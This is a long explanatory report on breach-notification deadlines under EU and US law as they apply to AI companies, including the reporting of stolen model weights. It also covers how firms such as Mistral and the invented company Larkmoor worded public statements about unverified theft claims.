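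The first report can be incomplete, with approximate numbers of people and records, and the company can send more details later. Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines*, a law firm's summary of separate EDPB guidance, warns that a company probably can't delay notification until it has finished assessing the risk. According to the EDPB, there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, whereas a company that fails to report a real one can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. Reporting is therefore usually the safer choice when the evidence is borderline.

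A supplier that processes personal data for a company must tell the company about a breach without undue delay and without waiting to assess the risk. According to the EDPB, the company in principle becomes aware of the breach when the supplier informs it. The supplier's wording can therefore affect when the company's reporting period starts. In the Mixpanel breach of November 2025, if Mixpanel's first message to OpenAI said that someone had taken OpenAI's users' data, the period started with that message. If the message described only a possible incident, OpenAI could reasonably have counted from 25 November, when it received the stolen dataset.

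A small AI company may have to file more reports than a large one if it has no office in the EU. A company with its main office in the EU can usually report to one lead authority. Digital Policy Alert notes that a company with no EU establishment must report to the authority in every country where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them. A Californian startup with customers in every EU country could have to file 27 reports within the same 72 hours.

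The deadline may soon get longer. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring companies to report to authorities only when the risk to people is high. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the EU's data-protection bodies supported both changes. The Commission also proposed a single EU portal where companies could report an incident under several laws at once (LexBlog, 2025).

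The EU's member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the single portal in favour of one in each country, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed on its own position. A company that already works to a 96-hour deadline would therefore be breaking the current law.

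### American state laws

Every American state has a breach-notification law, and a company generally has to follow the law of each state where affected people live. Most of these laws protect only listed types of data. California's list includes an email address combined with its password, and a name combined with a passport number, medical information or biometric data. Names and email addresses alone normally don't trigger these laws. The theft of a large archive of chatbot conversations might not trigger them either, if the conversations contained none of the listed details. The GDPR would cover the whole archive if it concerned people in the EU.

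State laws also differ on when the reporting period begins. Florida gives a company 30 days from when it determines that a breach occurred or has reason to believe that one did. Texas gives it 60 days, but only from when it determines that a breach occurred. If someone posts a convincing sample of allegedly stolen data on a forum, Florida's period could therefore begin while the company is still investigating and Texas's has not yet begun.

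California used to require companies to give notice of a breach without unreasonable delay, but since January 2026 they have had 30 days from when they discover the breach or are notified of it. They can take longer if the police ask them to wait, or if they need the time to determine the scope of the breach and secure their systems.

The second exception could be important for Mercor, which confirmed that the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM had affected it and 86 days later began telling individual contractors what the intruder had taken. If California's limit applied, Mercor would have to show that it discovered the theft of personal data much later than the attack, or that it needed nearly three months to establish the scope. A court might accept that it needed that long if the intruder had searched through terabytes of video, but the delay would be harder to justify for a small folder of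 passport scans.

### The SEC's four business days

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required publicly traded companies to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, but it must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

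Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have to follow this rule. It doesn't cover private companies, so it did not apply to the breaches at Mercor and Fireworks AI. A private AI developer becomes subject to it when the registration of its public share offering takes effect. Foreign companies with American listings, such as Alibaba, generally only have to pass on to American investors what they disclose elsewhere.

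The rule can cover thefts that privacy laws don't. If someone stole the source code or weights of a listed company's best model, investors would probably want to know, even if the files contained no personal data and nobody had been injured. The rule also covers incidents on a supplier's systems that the company uses. A company must still disclose a material theft even if it paid a ransom before deciding whether the theft was material.

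Some companies have filed before deciding whether an incident was material. In January 2024, Microsoft used Item 1.05 to disclose that Russian state hackers had read senior staff's emails, and said it had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to affect its finances materially. That May, an SEC official asked companies to put such early disclosures under another item of the form, so that investors could distinguish them from disclosures of incidents a company had found to be material.

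In May 2025, five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, but no repeal appears to have taken effect. They argued that the rule forces companies to publicise ongoing attacks and that extortionists use it to pressure victims. The second argument has some basis. In November 2023, the ransomware group AlphV reported one of its own victims to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack. The complaint had little legal value because the rule wasn't yet in force, but it showed that claimants know about reporting laws.

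### The Cyber Resilience Act and poisoned software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. Most of it applies only from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A manufacturer must report when an attacker exploits a weakness in its product or when a severe incident affects the product's security.

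An incident can be severe if it could lead to malicious code in the product or on users' systems, so a poisoned release would normally qualify, while the theft of a customer list usually wouldn't. According to *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026), the duty to report arises when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, and the report goes to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

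The first deadline is much shorter than the GDPR's. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide, the manufacturer must submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited weakness, or within one month of the main notification for a severe incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

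The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM happened before these duties began, but the separate attack on 21 October happened almost six weeks after. LiteLLM's maker learned of the October attack shortly before 13:00 UTC that day, so if it counts as a manufacturer, it had to send an early warning by about the same time on 22 October. Whether it counts depends on how it makes money from the software. The Act treats a company that sells an open-source product differently from a non-profit that only supports one, which it calls a steward. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* indicates that stewards will not have to report until a later date.

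The two package attacks on OpenAI happened before September. If the TanStack attack happened now, OpenAI would have a strong reason to send an early warning, because the intruders reached repositories containing the certificates used to sign its apps. OpenAI had found no altered software, but an incident that could lead to malicious code can be severe even if none has appeared.

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) cites the Commission's July guidance that a manufacturer must keep reporting after it stops supporting a product. The manufacturer doesn't have to search every old product for weaknesses, because the duty depends on what it knows. The law firm suggests considering a voluntary report when it is unclear whether an event qualifies.

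### When stolen model weights must be reported

California was the first American state to pass a law on incidents at companies developing the most powerful models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* gives the date of enactment as 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

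A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

Suppose a criminal group copied a model's weights in January and used the model in November to help make a poison that injured someone. SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until November at the earliest, and only if the developer learned that the stolen model had been involved. During those ten months, the state and other AI developers might not know that a group able to steal weights was active.

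The law also requires a company to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Read literally, this deadline doesn't cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, because it applies only to critical safety incidents and a theft doesn't become one until it has caused death or injury.

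An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have set a broader duty to report. It covered the theft of weights if the theft provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A theft by a terrorist group could have met that test immediately. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, and she and the legislature agreed on amendments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments brought the Act closer to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027.

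The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies the same death-or-injury condition to stolen weights but is stricter about timing. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't postpone the deadline by refusing to reach a conclusion. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

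If the duty were broader, a state office might receive a report of every suspicious download and miss the important ones, and a government file describing how thieves reached a lab's weights would itself be a target for thieves. But the laws already limit what becomes public. New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and Mayer Brown notes that California publishes only anonymised and combined information. The condition of injury therefore mainly stops the state from learning of a theft and warning other labs in confidence. New York's original test would have made such warnings easier, but it would also have led to more arguments about what counts as increased risk.

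Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights. It doesn't mention stolen weights.

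The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, fills much of this gap. Its signatories promise an initial report within five days of learning, or having reasonable grounds to suspect, that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

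The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for these systems. The delay would make little difference to whether a company must report a typical data theft, because this duty covers harm from the AI system itself, not every theft from the company that makes it.

### One claim over one week

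Suppose a publicly traded American AI company has users in Europe and throughout the United States. On Monday, a seller on a forum offers to sell the company's user records and source code, and includes a sample of 50 user records. Each contains a name, an email address and a passport number that the user supplied to prove their age. At 10:00 on Wednesday, staff match the sample to the company's records. On Friday, they find that the data came from a supplier that checks the passports. Nobody has yet verified the claim about the code.

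On Monday, the company has to investigate, but it probably doesn't have to report anything yet. It should record when it first saw the post and what it did next, because a regulator may later ask whether the investigation was short. If the sample already looks convincing, Florida's reporting deadline may start to run, since the company may have reason to believe there was a breach.

On Wednesday, the company becomes reasonably certain that someone has its users' personal data. Its GDPR report is due by 10:00 on Saturday, even though the company doesn't know the source. Stolen passport numbers can lead to identity fraud, so it should also prepare to tell the affected Europeans without waiting for the investigation to finish. California's 30-day period starts no later than Wednesday, so it ends no later than the Friday just over four weeks later. The company must also begin deciding whether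 the incident is material to investors.

**On Friday**, the company discovers the supplier's role. This doesn't restart the GDPR clock, and counting from Friday would make the company's report two days late, on Monday. The supplier must separately notify the company and any other customers whose data the thief took. If the company decides on Friday that the incident is material, it must file with the SEC by the following Thursday.

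The claim about the code creates no separate deadline while it is unverified. If the code is genuine, the company must reconsider whether the theft is material. It must also check whether the code contains keys that would let someone distribute a malicious version of its software, because a 24-hour deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act might then apply. SB 53 would require nothing during this week. Even if the seller also had the weights of the company's best model, a report would be due only under the EU's code of practice, or to investors if the theft was material.

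If the company's lawyers slowed the investigation to delay these deadlines, they would go against the GDPR's expectation of prompt checks and the SEC's rule against unreasonable delay. They would also give the thief more time to use the passport numbers.

### OpenAI's undisclosed intrusion in 2023

In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI.

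The Times, citing people familiar with the incident, reported that the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also did not consider the theft a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known connection to a foreign government.

Some employees worried that a country such as China could steal the company's technology in the same way. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to prevent such theft. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the dismissal was politically motivated. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure, that the company disagreed with his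 description of its security, and that it had dealt with the incident before he joined.

The executives' reasoning was weakest on national security. A company can rarely be sure who is behind an intrusion, and a private hacker can sell what he steals to a government. The FBI might have recognised the hacker's methods from another case, and OpenAI could have contacted the FBI without announcing the breach.

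Today's rules would probably not have required a public announcement either. The forum may have contained employees' names and messages. These would be personal data if the GDPR applied, but exposing technical discussions would rarely put the employees at risk. State breach-notification laws would apply only if someone had posted a detail those laws list, such as a passport number. The hacker took no model weights and injured nobody, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would apply. The Cyber Resilience Act would matter only if the discussions exposed something that threatened a product, such as a signing key or a weakness that attackers were exploiting.

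The EU's code of practice is less clear. OpenAI would have to send the AI Office a confidential report if a theft of design details counted as a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, which it might. But the code's only explicit example of a stolen asset is model weights, and OpenAI could argue that stealing forum discussions is much less serious. The SEC's rule would have required disclosure if OpenAI had been a listed company and had judged the theft to be material. Since the company's value depended largely on its technology, the theft of a detailed account of an unreleased model might well have been material.

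An AI lab can therefore lose important research secrets without having to tell the public. Secret training methods can be worth more to a competitor than a customer database, but reporting laws developed mainly to protect the people whose data is in such databases.

### Liability for how a company describes a breach

A company can also get into trouble for a report it does make. On 22 October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over how they had described their breaches. All four were victims of the same supply-chain compromise, in which Russian intelligence officers planted malicious code in Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program. None admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

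| Company | Penalty | How it described the attack or the risk | What the SEC said it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | As a hypothetical risk | Intruders had entered twice and copied gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | Access to a "limited number" of emails | The intruder had also reached at least 145 files in cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | In general terms | It had found the intrusion in its own systems |
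| Mimecast | $990,000 | Without the type of code copied or the number of encrypted credentials reached | The theft included much of the code for some components |

Avaya's case is the most useful warning for a company answering a breach claim. Its statement that the intruder had read a limited number of emails may have been accurate, but a reader would naturally assume that the intruder had reached nothing else. Unisys made a different mistake that is easy to repeat, because companies often reuse the same paragraph about cyber risk every year. A sentence saying that hackers "could" steal data becomes misleading once they have stolen it.

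Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the agency of judging the victims in hindsight and punishing them for leaving out details that investors did not need. Part of this criticism is persuasive, because requiring a company to list every type of file an intruder touched may bury the important facts and help the next intruder. The criticism is stronger for Mimecast, which omitted details, than for Unisys, which described real intrusions as hypothetical.

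The dissenters' view has since gained influence. Uyeda became the SEC's acting chairman in January 2025, and the agency's new cyber unit listed fraudulent cybersecurity disclosures among its priorities, which suggests more interest in deliberate deception than in incomplete wording. In the SEC's lawsuit against SolarWinds and its security chief, a judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, including those about how SolarWinds had described the attack after discovering it, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. But the laws behind the four settlements have not changed, investors can still sue over misleading statements, and a later SEC could return to the earlier approach.

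Other regulators can act too. In July 2020, the software company Blackbaud told customers that a thief had not accessed bank details or Social Security numbers. Its staff learned within days that this was wrong, but the company didn't correct the statement publicly until September. It later paid $3 million to the SEC, $49.5 million to a group of American states and $6.75 million to California. The Federal Trade Commission also brought a case over Blackbaud's security and its inaccurate notice. Consumer-protection laws of this kind apply to companies without listed shares, so a private AI startup could face similar claims.

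Private companies also sell shares to venture investors, and sometimes to buyers of employees' stock. American securities law prohibits fraud in those sales even though Item 1.05 doesn't apply. If an extortion group held a startup's training data and the startup told investors while raising money that it had never had a serious breach, it could face a fraud claim.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will prohibit frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A false assurance that nobody had stolen a dangerous model's weights could fall under this rule, even if the Act did not require the developer to report the theft. The New York State Senate's text of the Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. To rely on this exemption, a developer would need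 a record of what it knew and what it had searched when it made the statement.

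## What to say in public while a claim is unverified

A company that finds its name on a leak site usually has to answer customers and reporters before it knows whether the claim is true. Regulators can penalise a misleading answer, but an uninformative one is not much use to customers who want to know whether to change their passwords today.

### The parts of an early statement

An early statement should cover what someone claims, what the company has confirmed, what it has not yet checked, what users should do now, and when the company will give its next update.

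The company should describe the claim in its own words and make clear that it comes from someone else. It can usually leave out the group's name and the size of the alleged theft. At least one news report presented Lapsus$'s claim to have stolen 4 terabytes from Mercor as Mercor's own finding, and repeating such a figure makes that mistake more likely.

Listing what nobody has checked helps readers judge a finding of "no evidence", since investigators can learn little about the backups by searching the live database. It also protects the company from having to retract anything if investigators later find that data was stolen from the backups.

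Advice to users should name a specific action, which "remain vigilant" does not. If users can't do anything useful, the company should tell them so and explain why. It should also say when it will publish the next update, and publish it on time even if it has nothing new to report. Reporters then have a reason to wait, and staff don't have to respond to every rumour in between.

### A model statement and three revisions

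Suppose an invented company called Larkmoor sells an AI assistant to small businesses. On Tuesday, someone on a criminal forum offers 2 million of its customers' conversations and all its source code, and posts 40 conversations as a sample. Larkmoor could publish this:

> Tuesday, 15:00 UTC. Someone on a criminal forum claims to have copied our customers' conversations and our source code. We have not confirmed this. We are comparing the conversations in the post with our records. We have not yet checked our backups or the suppliers that hold conversations for us. If you have ever typed a password or access key into a conversation, please replace it now. We will post another update here by 15:00 on Wednesday, even if we have nothing new.

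On Wednesday morning, staff match 38 of the 40 conversations to Larkmoor's records. The company should publish this straight away instead of waiting until 15:00:

> Wednesday, 11:00 UTC. At least 38 of the 40 conversations in the post are genuine. We do not know how the seller got them or how many more the seller has. Our advice about passwords and access keys has not changed. We will post the next update by 17:00 on Thursday.

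On Thursday, investigators trace the conversations to a copy at a supplier:

> Thursday, 16:30 UTC. The conversations came from a copy that one of our suppliers held. It contained 310,000 conversations from 61,000 accounts, and we are treating all of them as stolen. The supplier shut the intruder out at 13:10 today. We are emailing the account holders. We have not finished examining the other files stored with the copy, and we still do not know whether the seller has our source code. We will post the next update by 12:00 on Saturday.

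A press officer would be tempted to write on Thursday that the theft involved "only conversations". That would have agreed with everything Larkmoor knew, but it would have lasted less than two days, because on Saturday investigators find access keys among the other files:

> Saturday, 10:00 UTC. The supplier's copy also contained access keys belonging to 900 customers. We disabled those keys at 09:20, so these customers' connections to Larkmoor have stopped working. We have emailed them instructions for creating new keys. We have still not confirmed or ruled out the claim about our source code. We will post the next update by 12:00 on Monday.

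Saturday's news is bad, but it doesn't contradict the earlier versions. Larkmoor should keep all four versions on the same page, with timestamps, so that a customer who read only Tuesday's can see what has changed. It should also not call the seller a liar just because the copy held 310,000 conversations instead of the 2 million claimed. The seller may have exaggerated, or may have a second source that nobody has found.

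### Common phrases and what they leave open

"We are aware of the claim" means only that someone at the company has seen it. Readers can't tell whether the company has started investigating or has already confirmed the theft. "We began investigating on Tuesday and have not confirmed the claim" is also short, and it tells them both.

A company can truthfully say "We have no indication" of a theft before anyone has looked for one. After hackers stole code from GitHub, the security firm Sophos wrote in *GitHub internal repositories breached* that it had "searched its internal estate" and found no evidence of compromise. This is better because Sophos says that it searched and roughly where. A customer would still need to know which signs the firm looked for and how far back its logs went.

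"Core systems" has no agreed meaning, and a company can decide which systems are core after learning which ones the intruder reached. Readers may also assume that everything else is unimportant. A customer whose contract is in a sales database doesn't care whether the company considers that database core. The company should name the systems in its statement, or at least describe the kind of data they hold.

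A count of the people affected, with the type of data they lost, is much harder to misread than a percentage or a phrase such as "a limited subset", which could describe any theft that didn't take everything. Notion was more specific with its customers after the breaches at its supplier Fireworks AI. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Notion AI*, reports that Notion's statement of 9 November put the share of affected workspaces at under 1 per cent, and that the exposed data included conversations with Notion's AI assistant. But readers can't judge the scale of a breach from a percentage without knowing the total. If a service had 5 million workspaces, just under 1 per cent could be almost 50,000, and one workspace may belong to a company with thousands of employees.

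### Mistral's statements in May 2026

Mistral faced a supply-chain compromise and a breach claim in the same week. Attackers published malicious versions of its software packages late on 11 May and early on 12 May. Outsiders reported the compromise quickly. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the malicious Python package at 05:49 UTC on 12 May, less than three hours after its removal.

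Mistral published its own advisory that day. Apostol, in *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*, quotes an early version: "Current investigation indicates that an affected developer device was involved." Mistral also wrote in a GitHub notice, which GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026) reproduces, "We have no indication that Mistral infrastructure was compromised." Mistral worded this carefully for the first days of an investigation, using "current" to signal that the finding might change. The advisory also listed which versions developers should look for and what to do about them.

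Then an account using TeamPCP's name offered about 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories, roughly 5 gigabytes, for $25,000. According to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, the seller promised to sell to only one buyer and threatened to leak everything if no buyer came forward within a week. The post listed some repository names but included no files that anyone could download and check.

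The claim was plausible even without a sample. MITRE lists source code theft among TeamPCP's known activities, and the malware in this campaign collected credentials developers use to reach their employers' code. Once Mistral said the attack involved a developer's device, the obvious question was what that developer's credentials gave access to. Apostol noticed that the advisory did not address the alleged theft of repositories.

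Mistral partly addressed the claim in a statement to the news site BleepingComputer. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the company confirmed the compromise of a "codebase management system" but said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories. Mistral also said the intruders had not compromised its hosted services, "managed user data", or research and testing environments. ForkLog's *A fake OpenAI repository spread an infostealer*, a weekly news roundup, gives a similar account but refers to "core source code" rather than core code repositories.

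GajShield's *TeamPCP hackers advertise Mistral AI code repos for sale* (2026) dates BleepingComputer's report to 14 May. Mistral marked its advisory "Investigation closed" the same day. In the final text, Mistral says the investigation "found" that a developer's device was involved, with "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure", but does not mention a codebase management system or any repositories. Mistral described that morning's revision in the change log only as "the latest information", so a returning reader could not tell from the log what had changed.

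### Whether the May statements were consistent

The advisory and the press statement can both be true. Many companies keep their code with an outside host such as GitHub, and Mistral might not count that as part of its "global infrastructure". If Mistral hosted the code on its own servers, "no impact" would be very hard to defend. Mistral's claim about its research environments is also compatible with the seller's description of the files, because someone can copy an experiment's code without touching the machines that run it.

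But a customer who read only the advisory, and not the technology press, would reasonably have concluded that nobody had entered Mistral's internal systems. Mistral had also changed its wording from "no indication" of a compromise to the firmer "no impact" around the time it was confirming a compromise to a reporter. GitLab's copy of the other notice, dated 18 May, still had the tentative wording four days after the investigation closed.

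On 11 September, Mistral AI's *Security advisories* page listed two advisories, neither about stolen repositories. Mistral had a possible reason for leaving the repositories out. The page says that Mistral publishes advisories for events that "can require customer review or action", and customers might have had nothing to do if TeamPCP had copied only Mistral's own code.

The repository names make that less certain. Hackread's list includes "pfizer-rfp-2025" and "cma-customer-care-internal". An RFP, or request for proposals, is a document that a large customer sends to possible suppliers. If those repositories were genuine and contained clients' documents, the clients needed to know, and Mistral may have told them privately. Mistral's assurance about "managed user data" doesn't clearly cover a client's document that an employee saved alongside code.

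Mistral's published comments also gave no number of stolen repositories, so TeamPCP's figure was the only one available. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, goes beyond the evidence by stating as fact that hackers stole 450 repositories containing source code and training data. It also says that Mistral described its "core systems" as unaffected. TechRadar's summary uses the same phrase, but Mistral's words, as TechRadar quotes them, are narrower and do not include it.

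GitHub handled the question of numbers better than Mistral did when TeamPCP stole from GitHub. Early reports mentioned about 4,000 repositories, and according to Sophos, GitHub publicly accepted a figure of about 3,800 as roughly right. Mistral could have done the same without revealing anything useful to an attacker, because the thieves already knew how many repositories they had.

### The September offer

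On 17 September 2026, a post titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum. The next day, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. Four days later, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) said the denial concerned a new breach and noted that the code looked a lot like the material from May.

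Mistral had confirmed in May that someone had compromised its codebase management system, so denying "any" break-in would contradict its own statement, while denying a "fresh" one would not. Mistral much more likely meant the latter, but a reader who had missed the news in May could easily have concluded that the company's code had never been stolen.

Neither version explains where the code came from. Even if nobody had broken into Mistral since May, the seller could have been selling the May files, files from a supplier or an employee's own computer, or fakes. Resale is the best explanation. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that TeamPCP had given other groups access to its stolen data in exchange for a share of any ransoms, so other criminals could still have had copies after Australian police arrested two alleged members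 on 26 August.

The resemblance between the two offers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a second thief who entered the same repositories in September would also have come away with similar files. The date of the newest code change would be a better test. If Mistral had found nothing newer than mid-May in a large sample, it could have written:

> Someone is again offering our source code for sale. Intruders copied some of our code in May. The files we have seen match that theft, and none is newer than 12 May. We have found no sign of a second intrusion.

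This would have answered the question in four sentences, but Mistral would have had to admit more plainly than it had in May that intruders copied its code. That may be why a company would prefer the shorter denial.

T-Mobile faced a similar offer in 2024. TechRadar's *T-Mobile denies it was hacked* reports that a well-known seller called IntelBroker advertised the phone company's source code and said it had been stolen that June. The article questioned how recent the proof was. T-Mobile denied that anyone had entered its infrastructure but said it was investigating a possible problem at a supplier, which gave customers at least one possible source for the files.

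### Reasons to speak early

The best reason to make a statement early is that it lets users protect themselves. In October 2026, seven months after TeamPCP's attack on LiteLLM, attackers poisoned it again and were testing stolen Amazon credentials within hours. A warning the next morning would have been too late for some victims. This reason is weaker when users can do nothing. Mistral's customers could remove a malicious package, but they couldn't do much about the theft of Mistral's internal code.

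Companies may also lose less trust by disclosing bad news themselves. Psychologists call this "stealing thunder", and several experiments support it. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) had people read about a company's crisis and varied whether the company or someone else revealed it first. Participants found the company more credible when it revealed the crisis first, and those who found it more credible also considered the crisis less severe.

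In three experiments, Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe (2014) kept the bad news the same and changed only who disclosed it. When the company disclosed the news itself, participants trusted it more, rated it more highly and were more willing to choose its products. The benefit was larger for companies with a poor reputation. An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe (2012) varied both who spoke first and whether the company tried to repair its reputation or gave only the facts. When the company spoke first, giving only the facts worked about as well as trying to repair its reputation. A security team can therefore probably publish a short factual notice without waiting for an elaborate apology.

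These results apply more to supply-chain compromises than to breach claims. A company that finds a poisoned package on its own machines can be the first to announce it, whereas an extortion group has already announced the theft by the time its victim sees the leak site. The problems were also real in the scenarios participants read. None of these experiments tested how people react when a company announces a possible theft that turns out not to have happened.

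The benefit may also disappear if the audience sees disclosure as a tactic. In a mock-trial experiment by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams (2003), a lawyer helped the client by revealing damaging evidence before the other side could. The advantage vanished when the opposing lawyer explained the tactic to jurors. A company that confesses to a small problem to distract from a larger one takes a similar risk, especially when the claimant has the files and can publish them.

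Researchers have also studied stock prices for evidence. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the breach, usually from the movement of the whole market, and compare this with what happened. Katherine Campbell and colleagues (2003), Huseyin Cavusoglu and colleagues (2004), and Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues (2006) used this method on announcements of security or privacy breaches.

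| Study | Announcements | Average effect on share price |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 43 | A fall of about 5.5% if confidential data was involved; no significant effect otherwise |
| Cavusoglu and colleagues | 66 | A fall of 2.1% within two days |
| Acquisti and colleagues | 79 | A fall of about 0.6%, which was short-lived |

Investors seem to dislike breaches, but the estimates vary too widely to be much help in predicting the cost of any one announcement. They also don't show whether a company would have done better by waiting to announce.

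Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) came closer to that question. They compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month of a voluntary disclosure and by about 3.6 per cent in the month when outsiders revealed an attack.

Silence accounts for only part of the $290 million. The three researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks, which would have cost more anyway. The study also leaves out attacks that companies kept secret, which presumably cost their shareholders nothing at the time. It is good evidence that companies withhold bad news and that investors react badly when they find out, but it doesn't measure the cost of waiting three days to check a sample.

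### Reasons to wait

An early warning may be a false alarm. If Notion had told its customers to replace their passwords when someone offered its supposed data for sale in June 2026, they would have done so needlessly, because the seller had fabricated the data. After several such warnings, people may ignore a real one. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found a similar effect with tornado warnings in the United States. They estimated that a tornado would kill between 12 and 29 per cent more people in areas where the rate of false warnings was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher.

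Breach warnings differ from tornado warnings because changing a password is much easier than taking shelter, and few people receive breach warnings from the same company every month. A company can also acknowledge a claim without asking anyone to act on it. It should save urgent instructions for when the sample looks genuine or the possible harm is severe, so that customers learn to take them seriously.

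Extortionists want publicity, and a public reply helps them get it. In an experiment by Laura Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper (2003), journalists found a company's spokesperson more credible when the spokesperson disclosed a crisis first, but they also became more interested in the story. Confirming a theft can also help the thief find a buyer. TeamPCP had posted no downloadable sample of Mistral's code, so the company's statement to BleepingComputer was probably the best evidence buyers had that the files were real. A sale would probably have mattered to the group, which had earned only a few tens of thousands of dollars from its thefts, according to an estimate by the Google analyst Austin Larsen reported in Mon Guide Finance.

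Staying silent would not have kept the offer secret, though, because several news sites had already covered it. A serious buyer could also have asked TeamPCP for a few files in private. A company can limit the publicity by not naming the group or linking to its post, but it shouldn't withhold a warning from people whose data is at risk just to lower the thief's price.

Disclosure can also help an attacker who is still inside. If a company announces that it has found one stolen credential, the intruder knows to switch to another. Publishing the details of a flaw before a supplier has fixed it endangers the supplier's other customers. These are good reasons to close the intruder's access before announcing anything and to leave out how the company detected the intrusion. They usually justify hours or days of silence, but less so once a claimant has posted on a public forum, because the claimant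 then expects the company to be looking.

Police work can justify a much longer delay. Mon Guide Finance reports that an analyst at Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, secretly joined TeamPCP's internal chat in March 2026 and could see the server where the group stored stolen credentials. Google revealed this only on 18 September, after the arrests, because an early public announcement would have ended the operation. Before then, it alerted Amazon, Microsoft and other providers so that they could revoke the credentials, then sent several hundred notifications to victims. A company asked to keep quiet for an investigation should find out whether it can still warn the people at risk privately.

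A company should speak publicly on the same day if users can do something to protect themselves or if reporters already have the story. Otherwise, it can reasonably take a day or two to compare the sample with its records. It should set that deadline when the claim arrives and name someone who can publish without further approval, because investigators will nearly always have more logs to check.
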